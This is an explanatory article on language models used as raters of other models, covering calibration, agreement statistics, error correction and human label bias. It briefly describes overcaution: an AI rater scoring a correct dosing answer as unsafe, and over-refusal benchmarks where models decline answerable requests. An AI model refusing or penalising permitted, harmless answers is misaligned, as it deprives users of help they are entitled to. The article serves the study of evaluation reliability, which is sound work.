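# Language models as raters: how miscalibrated scores distort evaluation and training

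## How language models are used to rate other models

A large language model (LLM) generates text in reply to a prompt, and its developers need to know whether its replies are correct, useful and safe. A short program can grade a multiple-choice exam, but an essay, a piece of advice or a refusal has no answer key, so people have traditionally read and scored such replies. Since 2023, developers have used other language models, called LLM raters, for much of this work. Researchers also call these models judges, graders, autoraters or evaluators, and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use them mostly because they save time and money. RAND, the American research institute, found that its best automatic grader did about as well as a small pilot group of non-experts, for several orders of magnitude less time and money.

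Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much paracetamol a healthy adult may take in a day. The chatbot answers, correctly, that the usual maximum is four grams, in doses at least four hours apart, and that more can damage the liver. An LLM rater instructed to score safety from 1 (dangerous) to 5 (safe) gives this a 2, although both the question and the answer are harmless. The score may be low because a drug limit next to a mention of liver damage resembles text about overdoses, but we can't tell from the score alone. Its effect on the chatbot and its users depends on how the developer uses it.

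### What a rater receives and returns

An LLM rater works from a prompt. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of LLM raters in multilingual research, lists what the prompt may contain: the original instruction, a source text, the answer under review, a rubric (written criteria for the scores), definitions of the labels, and a reference answer that counts as correct. In the paracetamol case, the prompt needs at least the question, the answer and a line on what scores of 1 and 5 mean. A developer could add a health service's dosing advice as the reference answer.

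Giving the rater reference material can greatly change its verdicts. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt also included a solution that GPT-4 had already worked out on its own, the failures fell to 3 of 20. GPT-4 had misgraded problems it could solve because the wrong answer in the prompt misled it. For topics too recent for the rater's training data, Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, recommend supplying context such as a news article, as long as it does not come from the system under test.

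A rater's output depends on the rating format. In direct scoring, the rater reads one answer and returns a number or a label such as "safe". In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers and returns the better one, or a tie. A rater can also return a probability, such as a 0.7 chance that the answer is unsafe, and the verdict then depends on where someone sets the cut-off. Developers may have the rater write out its reasoning first, score several qualities separately, or combine the verdicts of several raters.

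Pairwise comparison requires many more ratings as models are added, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. It also doesn't show how good either answer is, so the better of two dangerous answers still wins. Direct scoring requires fewer ratings but, as Zheng and colleagues noted, it may miss small differences between two answers, and its scores may drift when the developer replaces the rater with another model.

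Some raters are general-purpose chat models prompted to rate. Others have had extra training for the job. For example, NVIDIA made Nemotron Safety Guard by training an open eight-billion-parameter model on prompts and responses labelled as safe or unsafe and by type of hazard. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested it along with other raters. Healthcare studies mostly use general-purpose raters. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 43 of 49 studies used raters without any medical specialisation, and 27 relied on OpenAI's GPT family alone.

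### Measuring, filtering and rewarding

The most familiar use is measurement. A developer runs a model on a fixed set of prompts, has a rater score each reply, and reports the average or the share that passed. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of a safety training method, used one small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to score all ten of its safety benchmarks and four of its nine others; fixed rules scored the remaining five. One of the ten, XSTest, measured over-refusal, which is when a model declines requests it could and should have answered. The same function scored XSTest and three benchmarks of dangerous requests, with a setting for whether a refusal or an answer counted as right. A quirk in the rater could therefore affect the figures for both harm and over-refusal.

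Laboratories also use language models to rate their own models. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), xAI gave Grok several thousand requests that violated its safety policy, in six languages, and had a separate model grade whether Grok assisted or refused. The card reports a violation rate of 0.00 for plain requests, but no matching rate for refusals of harmless requests. The 0.00 reflects the grader's judgments as well as Grok's behavior. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of raters on Chinese safety questions, notes that besides the tested model, such a score depends on the mix of answers, where the reference draws the line between safe and unsafe, the wording of the rater's prompt, and how the evaluator handles disputed outputs.

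In filtering, a model's rating determines whether a text is kept or blocked. Rudd and colleagues describe language models that discard low-quality or irrelevant pages when a team builds a dataset from the web. Live systems use what the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in a page made with NVIDIA, calls a guardrail model. This is a classifier that labels content as safe or unsafe and identifies which policy the unsafe content breaks. It can screen the user's prompt before the main model receives it, or the reply before the user sees it. An output filter that blocked every answer scoring below 3 would prevent the user from seeing the paracetamol answer.

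The remaining use is training, through reinforcement learning. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, each answer is given a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable. People cannot score millions of answers during training, so developers often build a separate reward model first. Human raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number, learns to give the chosen answer the higher number. In the standard formulation, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices.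 Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten to every reward would fit the choices equally well. Once trained, the reward model scores each answer separately. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested reward models this way, counting the answer with the higher score as the preferred one.

A developer can also skip the human comparisons and take all or part of the reward directly from a prompted LLM rater. xAI does this for undesirable behaviour. An LLM rates its severity, and the training procedure lowers the reward accordingly, sometimes as a general penalty across several training environments.

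The 2 for the paracetamol answer could do the most damage in training. In a benchmark it slightly lowers an average, and in a filter it deprives one user of one answer. In training, if the correct answer earns a 2 and a reply that merely sends the user to a pharmacist earns a 5, the algorithm makes the referral more probable. Because the update changes parameters that the model uses for everything, it may do the same for questions about ibuprofen or sunburn. This makes the model less useful. A rater that makes the opposite error and gives a 5 to a wrong dose trains the model to recommend that dose, which can harm users.

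### Errors, calibration and agreement

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater by two probabilities, treating human judgment as the truth. The first, q₁, is the probability that the rater passes an answer that should pass. The second, q₀, is the probability that it fails an answer that should fail. The rater therefore rejects good answers at rate 1 − q₁ and accepts bad ones at rate 1 − q₀. If q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, the rater passes everything, and the model under test scores 100% however bad it is. In less extreme cases, a formula can correct the reported score if both probabilities are known.

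The usual names for these errors are confusing because "false positive" means opposite things in different papers. Lee and colleagues treat "correct" as the positive class, so a false positive is a bad answer that the rater passed. *Who Judges the Judges?* treats "unsafe" as positive, so its false positives are safe answers that the rater flagged.

A threshold converts scores into verdicts by setting the point on the scale at which the verdict changes. With a pass mark of 3, the paracetamol answer fails. Lowering the mark to 2 would pass it, but would also pass every dangerous answer that the rater scored 2. Moving the threshold can reduce the number of good answers that fail or the number of bad answers that pass, but only at the expense of increasing the other. Reducing both requires a rater that better separates good answers from bad ones.

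A fixed threshold makes sense only if the rater's scores are calibrated, meaning that a 2 corresponds to the same point on the reference scale whichever model, topic or group of people the text comes from. If the rater gives safe baking advice a 5 and equally safe medical advice a 2, a chatbot that answers many medical questions will look more dangerous than one that answers few. One way to measure such errors is to average the distance between the rater's scores and the reference scores. RAND reports normalized mean absolute errors between 9 and 25 percentage points for its automatic graders. On a scale from 1 to 5, an error of 25 percentage points is one full point.

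Pairwise tests cannot detect this fault because they check only which answer the rater scores higher. Suppose experts give the paracetamol answer a 5 and a sloppier version a 4, while the rater gives them a 2 and a 1. The rater passes the test because it ordered the pair as the experts did, even though it gave both answers failing scores.

A rater's confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often its verdicts are right, so that about 80% of verdicts given with 80% confidence are correct. xAI measured confidence calibration for Grok's own exam answers. It sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, compared average confidence with actual accuracy in each band, and combined the gaps into one error figure. The error was 0.58 for Grok 4 and 0.19 for the single-agent mode of Grok 4.20. A separate LLM judge decided which answers were correct, so these figures depend partly on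 that judge's verdicts.

Most studies that check a rater against people begin with the percentage of cases in which the two agree. This percentage can be high even for a bad rater. If people judge 95 of 100 answers safe and five unsafe, a rater that labels every answer "safe" agrees with them on 95 answers but misses all five unsafe ones. Its labels give no information about which answers are safe, because they are all the same. If the rater also reported 95% confidence in each label, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

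Chance-corrected agreement is the usual remedy. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement, p_o, and subtracts the agreement p_e that two raters would reach by chance given how often each uses each label: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). The reference labels 95% of answers safe and the rater labels 100% safe, so p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The numerator is 0.95 − 0.95, and kappa is zero. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea and also handles more than two raters and missing labels. Two further invented raters with the same 95% agreement show how much that figure leaves open:

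| Rater | Agreement | Unsafe answers caught (of 5) | Safe answers rejected (of 95) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything safe | 95% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Errs in both directions | 95% | 3 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Errs only by rejecting | 95% | 5 | 5 | 0.64 |

Kappa distinguishes the three but does not show which kind of error a rater makes. A hospital and a children's tutoring service could reasonably choose different rows. *Who Judges the Judges?* therefore recommends reporting both the share of unsafe answers caught and the share of safe answers flagged. It recommends measuring the second on risky questions, where false alarms matter most.

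Human raters also show a gap between percent agreement and kappa. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to code research papers on yes-or-no questions. The assistants matched the lead authors' consensus on 81% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51. By the kappa formula, chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement.

### Origin and spread

Zheng and colleagues named the method "LLM-as-a-judge" and published the first systematic study of it in 2023, when other groups were also trying it. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding, and collected answers from six models. They then had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on which of two answers was better, and compared the roughly 3,000 votes with GPT-4's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time on first-turn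 answers, and the human raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

Those agreement rates did much to justify the later use of language models as raters, but they support less than that use suggests. Random voting would agree with the human votes 50% of the time without ties and 33% with them. GPT-4 closed about 70% of the gap between random and perfect agreement without ties, and about half of it with them. Agreement rose from 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better. GPT-4 also scored single answers out of ten, but the study converted those scores into preferences before comparing them with the human votes, so it never tested whether a 7 from GPT-4 meant the same as a 7 from a person. The study recorded biases linked to an answer's position, length and authorship, and acknowledged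 that it largely neglected safety.

By 2026, using language models as raters had become common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. LLM raters appeared in fewer than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, while human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) covers 134 studies in medicine. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls automated evaluations, which often use an LLM as grader, "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare models.

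The 46% figure comes from language models that read the papers and classified each by whether it used an LLM rater. Yang and colleagues checked the results by hand on 110 papers. The models' combined answer was right 95% of the time, but about one in six of the papers they flagged did not use an LLM rater. Later filtering removed some of these errors, so the true share is probably only a little below 46%. Of the 2025 papers in Yang and colleagues' collection, only 16% explicitly compared an LLM rater's verdicts with those of people.

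## How rating errors change a measured result, and what statistics can correct

Most papers that use an LLM rater do not compare its verdicts with people's. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether a reported score is too high or too low, because the direction of the error depends on the rater's two error rates and on how good the tested model is.

Lee and colleagues express the dependence in one formula. Let θ be the true rate, meaning the share of a model's answers that people would pass. As before, q₁ is the probability that the rater passes a good answer, and q₀ the probability that it fails a bad one. The pass rate that the rater reports will then be, on average,

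p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

The first term is the share of answers that are good and pass. The second is the share that are bad but pass, the false accepts.

A rater with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 wrongly rejects one good answer in ten and wrongly accepts three bad answers in ten. The formula becomes p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ, so a model with a true rate of 50% scores 60%, and a model with a true rate of 95% scores 87%. The reported and true rates are equal only when θ = 0.3 + 0.6θ, or θ = 0.75. Below that point the score is too high because the model gives enough bad answers for false accepts to outnumber false rejections. Above it, the balance reverses and the score is too low. For any imperfect rater, the crossing point is (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁).

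The factor of 0.6 also shrinks differences. If a model improves by ten points, the measured improvement is six points, provided the rater's error rates stay the same.

The distortion can be large in safety tests, where most replies are safe. Suppose 50 of a model's 10,000 replies are unsafe, and the rater flags 90% of unsafe replies and 2% of safe ones. It flags 45 unsafe replies and 199 safe ones. The reported violation rate is 2.4%, about five times the true 0.5%, and four in five of the flagged replies are safe.

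### Correcting the pass rate

Solving the formula for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For the score of 60% above, the formula gives (0.6 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0.5, the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM raters, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

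The denominator is the gap between the rate at which the rater passes good answers, q₁, and the rate at which it passes bad ones, 1 − q₀. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the gap is 0.6, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate moves the corrected result by 1.7 points. With q₁ = 0.6 and q₀ = 0.5, the gap is 0.1, and the same error moves the result by ten points. If q₀ + q₁ equals 1, the rater passes good and bad answers equally often, so its pass rate is the same for every model and no formula can recover θ from it.

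Nobody knows q₀ and q₁ exactly. A team estimates them by having people label a sample of answers that the rater has also scored. If people pass m₁ of these answers and fail m₀, the estimate of q₁ is the share of the m₁ good answers that the rater passes, and the estimate of q₀ is the share of the m₀ bad answers that it fails. The rater also scores n further answers that have no human label. The variance of the corrected result is then approximately

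[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Running the rater on more answers shrinks only the first term. Reducing the other two takes more human labels, so past some point more automatic scoring barely narrows the confidence interval. For the rater with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rate of 50%, and 100 human-labelled answers of each type, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points when the rater scores 1,000 more answers and about ±9 with unlimited scoring.

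Lee and colleagues simulated this rater 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates, with 1,000 scored answers and 200 labelled ones. Confidence intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 values. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the rater and a tenth of the human votes to estimate its errors, then corrected the win rates of six models. The 95% intervals contained the win rate from human votes in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to rank models that are close in quality.

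A team with 200 human labels could also ignore the rater and report the share of those 200 answers that people passed. At a true rate of 50%, this gives an interval of ±7 points, which is narrower than the corrected rater's interval. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the corrected rater does better. A rater that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be at least about 85% accurate. At 90%, it does better only for models with true rates between 17% and 83%, which excludes a model that nearly always answers acceptably. None of the seven raters they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where rating is easier.

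Choosing carefully which answers to label makes the intervals somewhat shorter. For example, if the same rater reports a pass rate of 84%, Lee and colleagues' approximate rule would assign about 150 of 200 labels to good answers and 50 to bad ones. A team can aim for this split only if it has some way to find good and bad answers before labeling them.

The correction also works for scores with more than two levels. A table then replaces q₀ and q₁. For each score an answer could deserve, it lists the probability that the rater gives each possible score. In a simulation of 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale, the rater gave middle scores too often and rated 312 papers "weak accept" when only 250 deserved it. The correction brought the estimate to 265. Each extra level adds probabilities to estimate, so a five-point safety scale requires many more human labels than a pass-or-fail judgement.

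All these results treat the human labels as the truth. If the people who made them share a bias, the correction reproduces it.

### When the rater's errors differ between models

Suppose people would pass 80% of model A's answers and 85% of model B's. The rater fails 80% of the bad answers from either model. It passes 95% of A's good answers but only 85% of B's, perhaps because B writes in a style that the rater marks down. The expected scores are:

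- Model A: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80
- Model B: 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.20 ≈ 0.75

The worse model leads by five points. A team might try to correct this by pooling human labels for both models' outputs and estimating, say, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.8. The correction then gives A about 86% and B about 79%. The ranking is still wrong, and the false lead has grown from five points to seven.

No other shared values of q₀ and q₁ would fix the order. For any rater better than chance, the corrected result rises with the observed pass rate, so the model with the higher raw score stays ahead. More data would only make the team more certain of the wrong order. Correcting each model with its own error rates gives the correct results, 80% and 85%, but requires human-labelled answers from both models.

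If the team knows what causes the difference, it may need fewer labels. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing answers by a feature such as length, correcting each group separately and then averaging. This works if the rater treats A's and B's answers alike within each group. If the rater reacts to something other than length, the error remains.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that a rater can reverse a whole ranking. This happens when the rater's answers serve as the key to a test of yes-or-no questions, and several newer models are right wherever the rater is right and also on some questions that it gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers contradicts the key and counts as a mistake, so the best model receives the lowest score. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, they used the answers of Llama 3 70B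 as the key for the ten highest-ranked models. Llama was right on 79% of the questions, but using its answers as the key greatly changed the ranking.

They also calculate that a rater that agrees with people on a share r of answers can misstate a model's score by up to 1 − r in either direction. The rater can therefore rank two models in the wrong order unless their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, which GPT-4 reached on MT-Bench, the required gap is 30 points. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing their order from agreement alone would take a rate above 99% for every model. This is a worst case, and a rater with similar errors on both models will usually do much better, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show whether the errors are similar.

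### How many human labels a rater can save

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), another way to combine many rater verdicts with a few human ones, estimates the rater's average error directly. Suppose a rater passes 78% of 10,000 answers. On 200 other answers from the same test, it passes 80% and people pass 74%. The rater is about six points too generous, so the PPI estimate is 78 − 6 = 72%. A refinement called PPI++ mixes this estimate with the plain human average, using the weights that give the lowest variance, so that a poor rater does not make the result less precise than human labels alone.

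The figures below compare the methods for the rater with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 when the true rate is 50%. They assume unlimited rater verdicts and 200 human labels on randomly chosen answers.

| Method | Result | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 10 points too high | The rater's errors cancel out |
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points | The labelled answers represent the test |
| Correction using q₀ and q₁ | ±8.9 points | The rater has the same error rates on the labelled answers as on the test |
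| PPI with the best weights | ±5.5 points | The labelled answers represent the test |

The correction using q₀ and q₁ is less precise because it ignores how many of the labelled answers were good. For the same reason, it still works when the labelled sample contains a different share of good answers from the test. Suppose a team labelled an older batch in which only 25% of answers were good, while half the test answers are good. The rater overestimates the share of good answers by 20 points on the older batch but by only 10 on the test. Basic PPI would subtract 20 from the observed 60% and report 40%, while the correction using q₀ and q₁ would still give the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this weakness of PPI in simulation. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most PPI methods also require the team to choose what to label without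 regard to earlier results. A team that has people label the closest contests first needs a version designed for that.

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many human labels any such method can save. The limit applies to methods that give the right answer on average and use only the verdicts, without modelling how a prompt's content affects them. If ρ is the correlation between the human and rater verdicts on a model's answers, the rater can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also prove that PPI with the best weights approaches this limit as the number of rater verdicts grows.

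Their main theorem covers tested models that are at least as good as the rater. If the rater agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model gives acceptable answers, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the multiplier is at most two. So adding the rater's scores to 500 human labels gives at most the precision of 1,000 human labels, however many answers the rater scores.

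The reason is that a strong model rarely fails. Suppose 90 of its 100 answers are good, and the rater again has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. The rater rejects seven of the ten bad answers but also nine good ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. It disagrees with people on 12 answers, which is more than the ten the model gets wrong. Here ρ² is 0.24 and the multiplier is 1.3, so 500 human labels are worth about 660.

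Even a rater with high agreement may save no human labels. A rater that passed nine answers in ten at random would give this model the correct score, 90%, and would agree with people on 82% of its answers. But the team would need as many human labels to find out that the score was correct as it would without the rater.

Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below two on MMLU and MT-Bench in every case except one, when the leading models of the time rated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MMLU they were often well below two. Replacing the rater's yes-or-no verdicts with probabilities helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the rater, the multiplier slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was five points less accurate than the rater, but stayed below two for stronger models.

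These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the rater compares with the tested model. The limit of two does not apply when the rater agrees with people more often than the model succeeds. This can happen when a strong rater assesses a weak model, when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised rater. A rater that makes half as many mistakes as the model raises the limit to four.

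The score in a safety test is the share of safe replies. If a model replies safely 99.5% of the time, the rater must agree with people on more than 99.5% of replies to qualify for the exception to the limit. This requirement holds even though recognising bomb-making instructions is easier than writing them.

### Confidence in single verdicts

A corrected average does not show which verdicts are wrong. Filtering and training depend on individual verdicts, so both would benefit from a reliable confidence score for each one. A team could then send doubtful cases to human reviewers or give those cases less weight in training. But LLM raters' confidence scores are usually too high for their actual accuracy.

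Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, estimate confidence from a rater's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They take the activations from a middle layer at the last token of the rater's output. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of these numbers, converts them into a probability that the verdict is right. They fit the probe's weights, without changing the rater, by minimising the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one).

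The probes were trained and tested on separate parts of PPE, a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of answers. In just over half the pairs, one answer was objectively correct, and in the rest a person had chosen the better one. The probes were compared with the confidence the rater stated in words, and with the share of ten repeated runs that gave the same verdict. Each method was scored by the average gap between confidence and accuracy over ten bands of confidence.

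For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the objective part of PPE, the gap was 13 percentage points for stated confidence, 20 for repeated runs and 2.5 for the probe. On JudgeBench, which the probe had not seen in training, the gap was 14.5 points for stated confidence and about 8 for the probe. The probe needs one run of the rater, compared with ten for the repeated-run method.

On RewardBench, another unseen benchmark, the probe did worse than stated confidence, with a gap of 6.7 points against 4.5. RewardBench is easier, so a rater that reports near certainty is usually right. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the result to the probe's cautious estimates, which they regard as an advantage in areas such as medical advice. The best source of confidence therefore depends on how hard the cases are, which a team may not know in advance.

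A well-calibrated probe can still be bad at finding mistakes, because it could give every verdict the same confidence. Radharapu and colleagues also measured how often a probe gives a right verdict more confidence than a wrong one. On JudgeBench, the figure ranged from 52% to 71% across seven raters, where guessing would give 50%. At the low end of that range, a reviewer who checked the least confident verdicts would find few more errors than one who checked verdicts at random.

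The method requires access to the rater's activations, which outside users don't have for most commercial models. It also requires verdicts already labelled right or wrong. In the preference half of PPE, a verdict is "right" if it matches the choice that one person made, so the probe learns to predict agreement with such choices. If the developer retrains the rater, the probe may need retraining too.

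### Calibration by group

A rater can be well calibrated overall but overconfident in some groups of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats such biases as calibration errors within groups. Its method, CaLLM, adjusts the rater's confidence to match human choices in many overlapping groups at once, an aim that statisticians call multicalibration.

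CaLLM starts with a rater's stated confidence that a person would prefer the first of two answers. It separately converts both answers into lists of numbers that represent their content and subtracts one list from the other. An algorithm then uses these differences and the original confidence to find patterns in where the rater departs from human choices, and corrects the confidence accordingly. The user does not have to specify the patterns in advance. Since the method needs only the stated confidence from the rater, it also works with commercial models.

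The test used Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, as the rater on five datasets of between 709 and 73,900 comparisons. It measured errors linked to the order of the answers, their length, and whether they came from the rater's own model family. One dataset did not record which models wrote the answers, so there were 14 combinations of dataset and bias. CaLLM had the smallest error in 11 of them. Its median error reduction was 64% for order, 60% for length and 46% for model family, compared with 36%, 22% and 31% for the best of four other methods, each designed for one bias. In a stricter comparison, CaLLM did better in all 14 cases than methods that use human labels to fit a single overall correction.

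Supplying the groups explicitly helped further, reducing the remaining length error by about a third on average. The proofs show that CaLLM can correct a bias only if the numbers representing the answers contain information about where the rater errs, and naming the group supplies that information directly. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, because they provide few human labels to learn from.

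Because CaLLM uses the content of the answers, it can change verdicts as well as confidence. Accuracy rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. On the three largest datasets, accuracy reached only 67% to 69%, so the adjusted rater's verdict still differed from the reference choice in nearly a third of comparisons.

All of this depends on that choice being the right standard. If voters favour longer answers whatever their quality, CaLLM will train the rater's confidence to favour them too. The prompts in the largest dataset, PKU, concern safety, but the study counts the more helpful answer as correct. A rater calibrated this way gets better at predicting helpfulness, which is the wrong target for a filter if the more helpful answer is also the more dangerous one.

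### Carrying a calibration to a new domain

A team may have human labels for one kind of task and want to use the rater on another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well simple adjustments fitted on one task work on another. One of these, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of each confidence by a fitted number. Dividing by 2 turns 95% into about 81%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, so it can also shift all confidences up or down.

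Afrin and Shihab used eight tasks, including arithmetic, coding and summarisation, with 40 questions each. Two small models wrote the answers, and 13 raters estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers fitted each adjustment on 24 questions from one task and tested it on 24 from another, for 1,176 transfers in total.

In the main set of 448 transfers, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made the Brier score worse 34% of the time, and temperature scaling fitted on the old task did so 13% of the time. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 labelled answers from the new task made the score worse 9% of the time and reduced the average from 0.41 to 0.24. However, a rater that always answered "50%" would score 0.25. The eight small raters in this set had been so overconfident that much of the gain could have come from moving their confidence toward 50%.

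Four stronger raters started with a better score, 0.30. For them, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made scores worse in 55% of transfers, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved the average to about 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, showed the same pattern.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the difference in accuracy between two tasks is not enough to predict a failed transfer. Suppose a rater gives half the answers a confidence of 25% and the other half 75%, and both figures are right. On a new task, the answers rated 25% are correct 75% of the time, and those rated 75% are correct only 25% of the time. Average accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but every confidence on the new task is wrong by 50 percentage points. In the experiments, the correlation between the accuracy difference and the harm from Platt scaling was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09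 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the other small model wrote the answers.

They also built a statistical test that flags a transferred calibration only when its error must exceed a chosen tolerance. In simulation the test raised no false alarms, but with 1,024 labels from each task it detected only 13% of the bad transfers. A team with a few labels from the new task would do better to use them to refit the calibration.

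This study used no human raters. It checked answers with fixed rules on six tasks and by text overlap with a reference answer on the other two, with a small model deciding borderline cases. The results therefore concern factual and technical correctness. Sixteen labels may well be too few for questions of safety or preference, where people disagree.

Better calibration can also make decisions worse if the threshold stays the same. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with a confidence of at least 50% and assigned a penalty to each wrong decision and each abstention. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks moved many confidences below the threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73. The scaling kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so a different threshold could have restored the earlier decisions.

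## What human ratings contain and how models inherit it

Human labels serve as the reference for statistical corrections, and they also shape the rater in three ways. A team can train the rater on them, as when a reward model learns from people's choices or a classifier learns from posts that people marked as toxic. The team can tune the rater by trying several models, prompts or thresholds and keeping the combination that best matches the human labels. It can also certify the finished rater by comparing its verdicts with people's and reporting the agreement.

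### Training, tuning and certifying

Language models often produce the preference labels used in training. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that human raters made the choices in HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4-class models made those in UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture. A reward model trained on UltraFeedback therefore learns a language model's preferences, and any human bias in those preferences must have come through that language model's own training.

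*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tuned three LLM raters to match the judgments of 19 undergraduates. The students and the raters judged the same responses to 40 maths questions, and the researchers tried each rater under four settings to find those that came closest to the students. They wanted the raters to stand in for human readers, so they meant to reproduce the students' mistakes as well. A team that wanted correct verdicts but tuned its raters this way would reproduce those mistakes unintentionally.

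To certify its LLM rater, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) had three volunteers score a sample of texts with the same rubric. On average, the rater scored texts written with GPT models 0.33 points higher than the volunteers did, and texts written with Claude models 0.16 points higher. A check like this can expose errors that the rater makes and people don't. The study calls agreement among people "the practical ceiling" for an automated scorer, but that ceiling applies to measured agreement, and a rater could be more accurate than the people who check it.

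Certifying a model by its agreement with human raters cannot expose an error that the raters also make. Suppose people judge 1,000 acceptable posts in each of two dialects, and wrongly flag 200 in the first dialect and 50 in the second. A model that copies every label has 100% agreement and a kappa of 1, but it wrongly flags four times as many posts in the first dialect. A model that flags none of the posts makes no errors, but it agrees with the human raters on only 87.5% of them and has a kappa of zero, so a team that chose between the two by agreement would pick the biased model.

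Finding such a bias requires a comparison that does not rely on human labels. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models the same 20 messages in Standard American English and in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar. Eighteen of the models called the African American English version toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was nine percentage points. Törnberg argues that comparing a model with a small set of human labels would probably miss this bias. The audit included no human raters, so it doesn't show whether people would have made the same error on these messages.

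### How people use a severity scale

Human raters can differ both in what they find harmful and in what they mean by a given score. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) separates two abilities that a rater needs to respond to severity. Let U = 1 if an item is unsafe according to some reference.

- **Ordering severity:** a higher score should mean a more serious violation, so P(U = 1 | score = s) should rise with s.
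- **Telling levels apart:** unsafe items should get higher scores than safe ones, so P(score ≥ s | U = 1) should be at least P(score ≥ s | U = 0).

If a rater gives every safe image a 0 and every unsafe image a random score from 1 to 4, the scores separate safe images from unsafe ones but don't rank the unsafe ones by severity. An image rated 4 is, on average, no worse than one rated 1.

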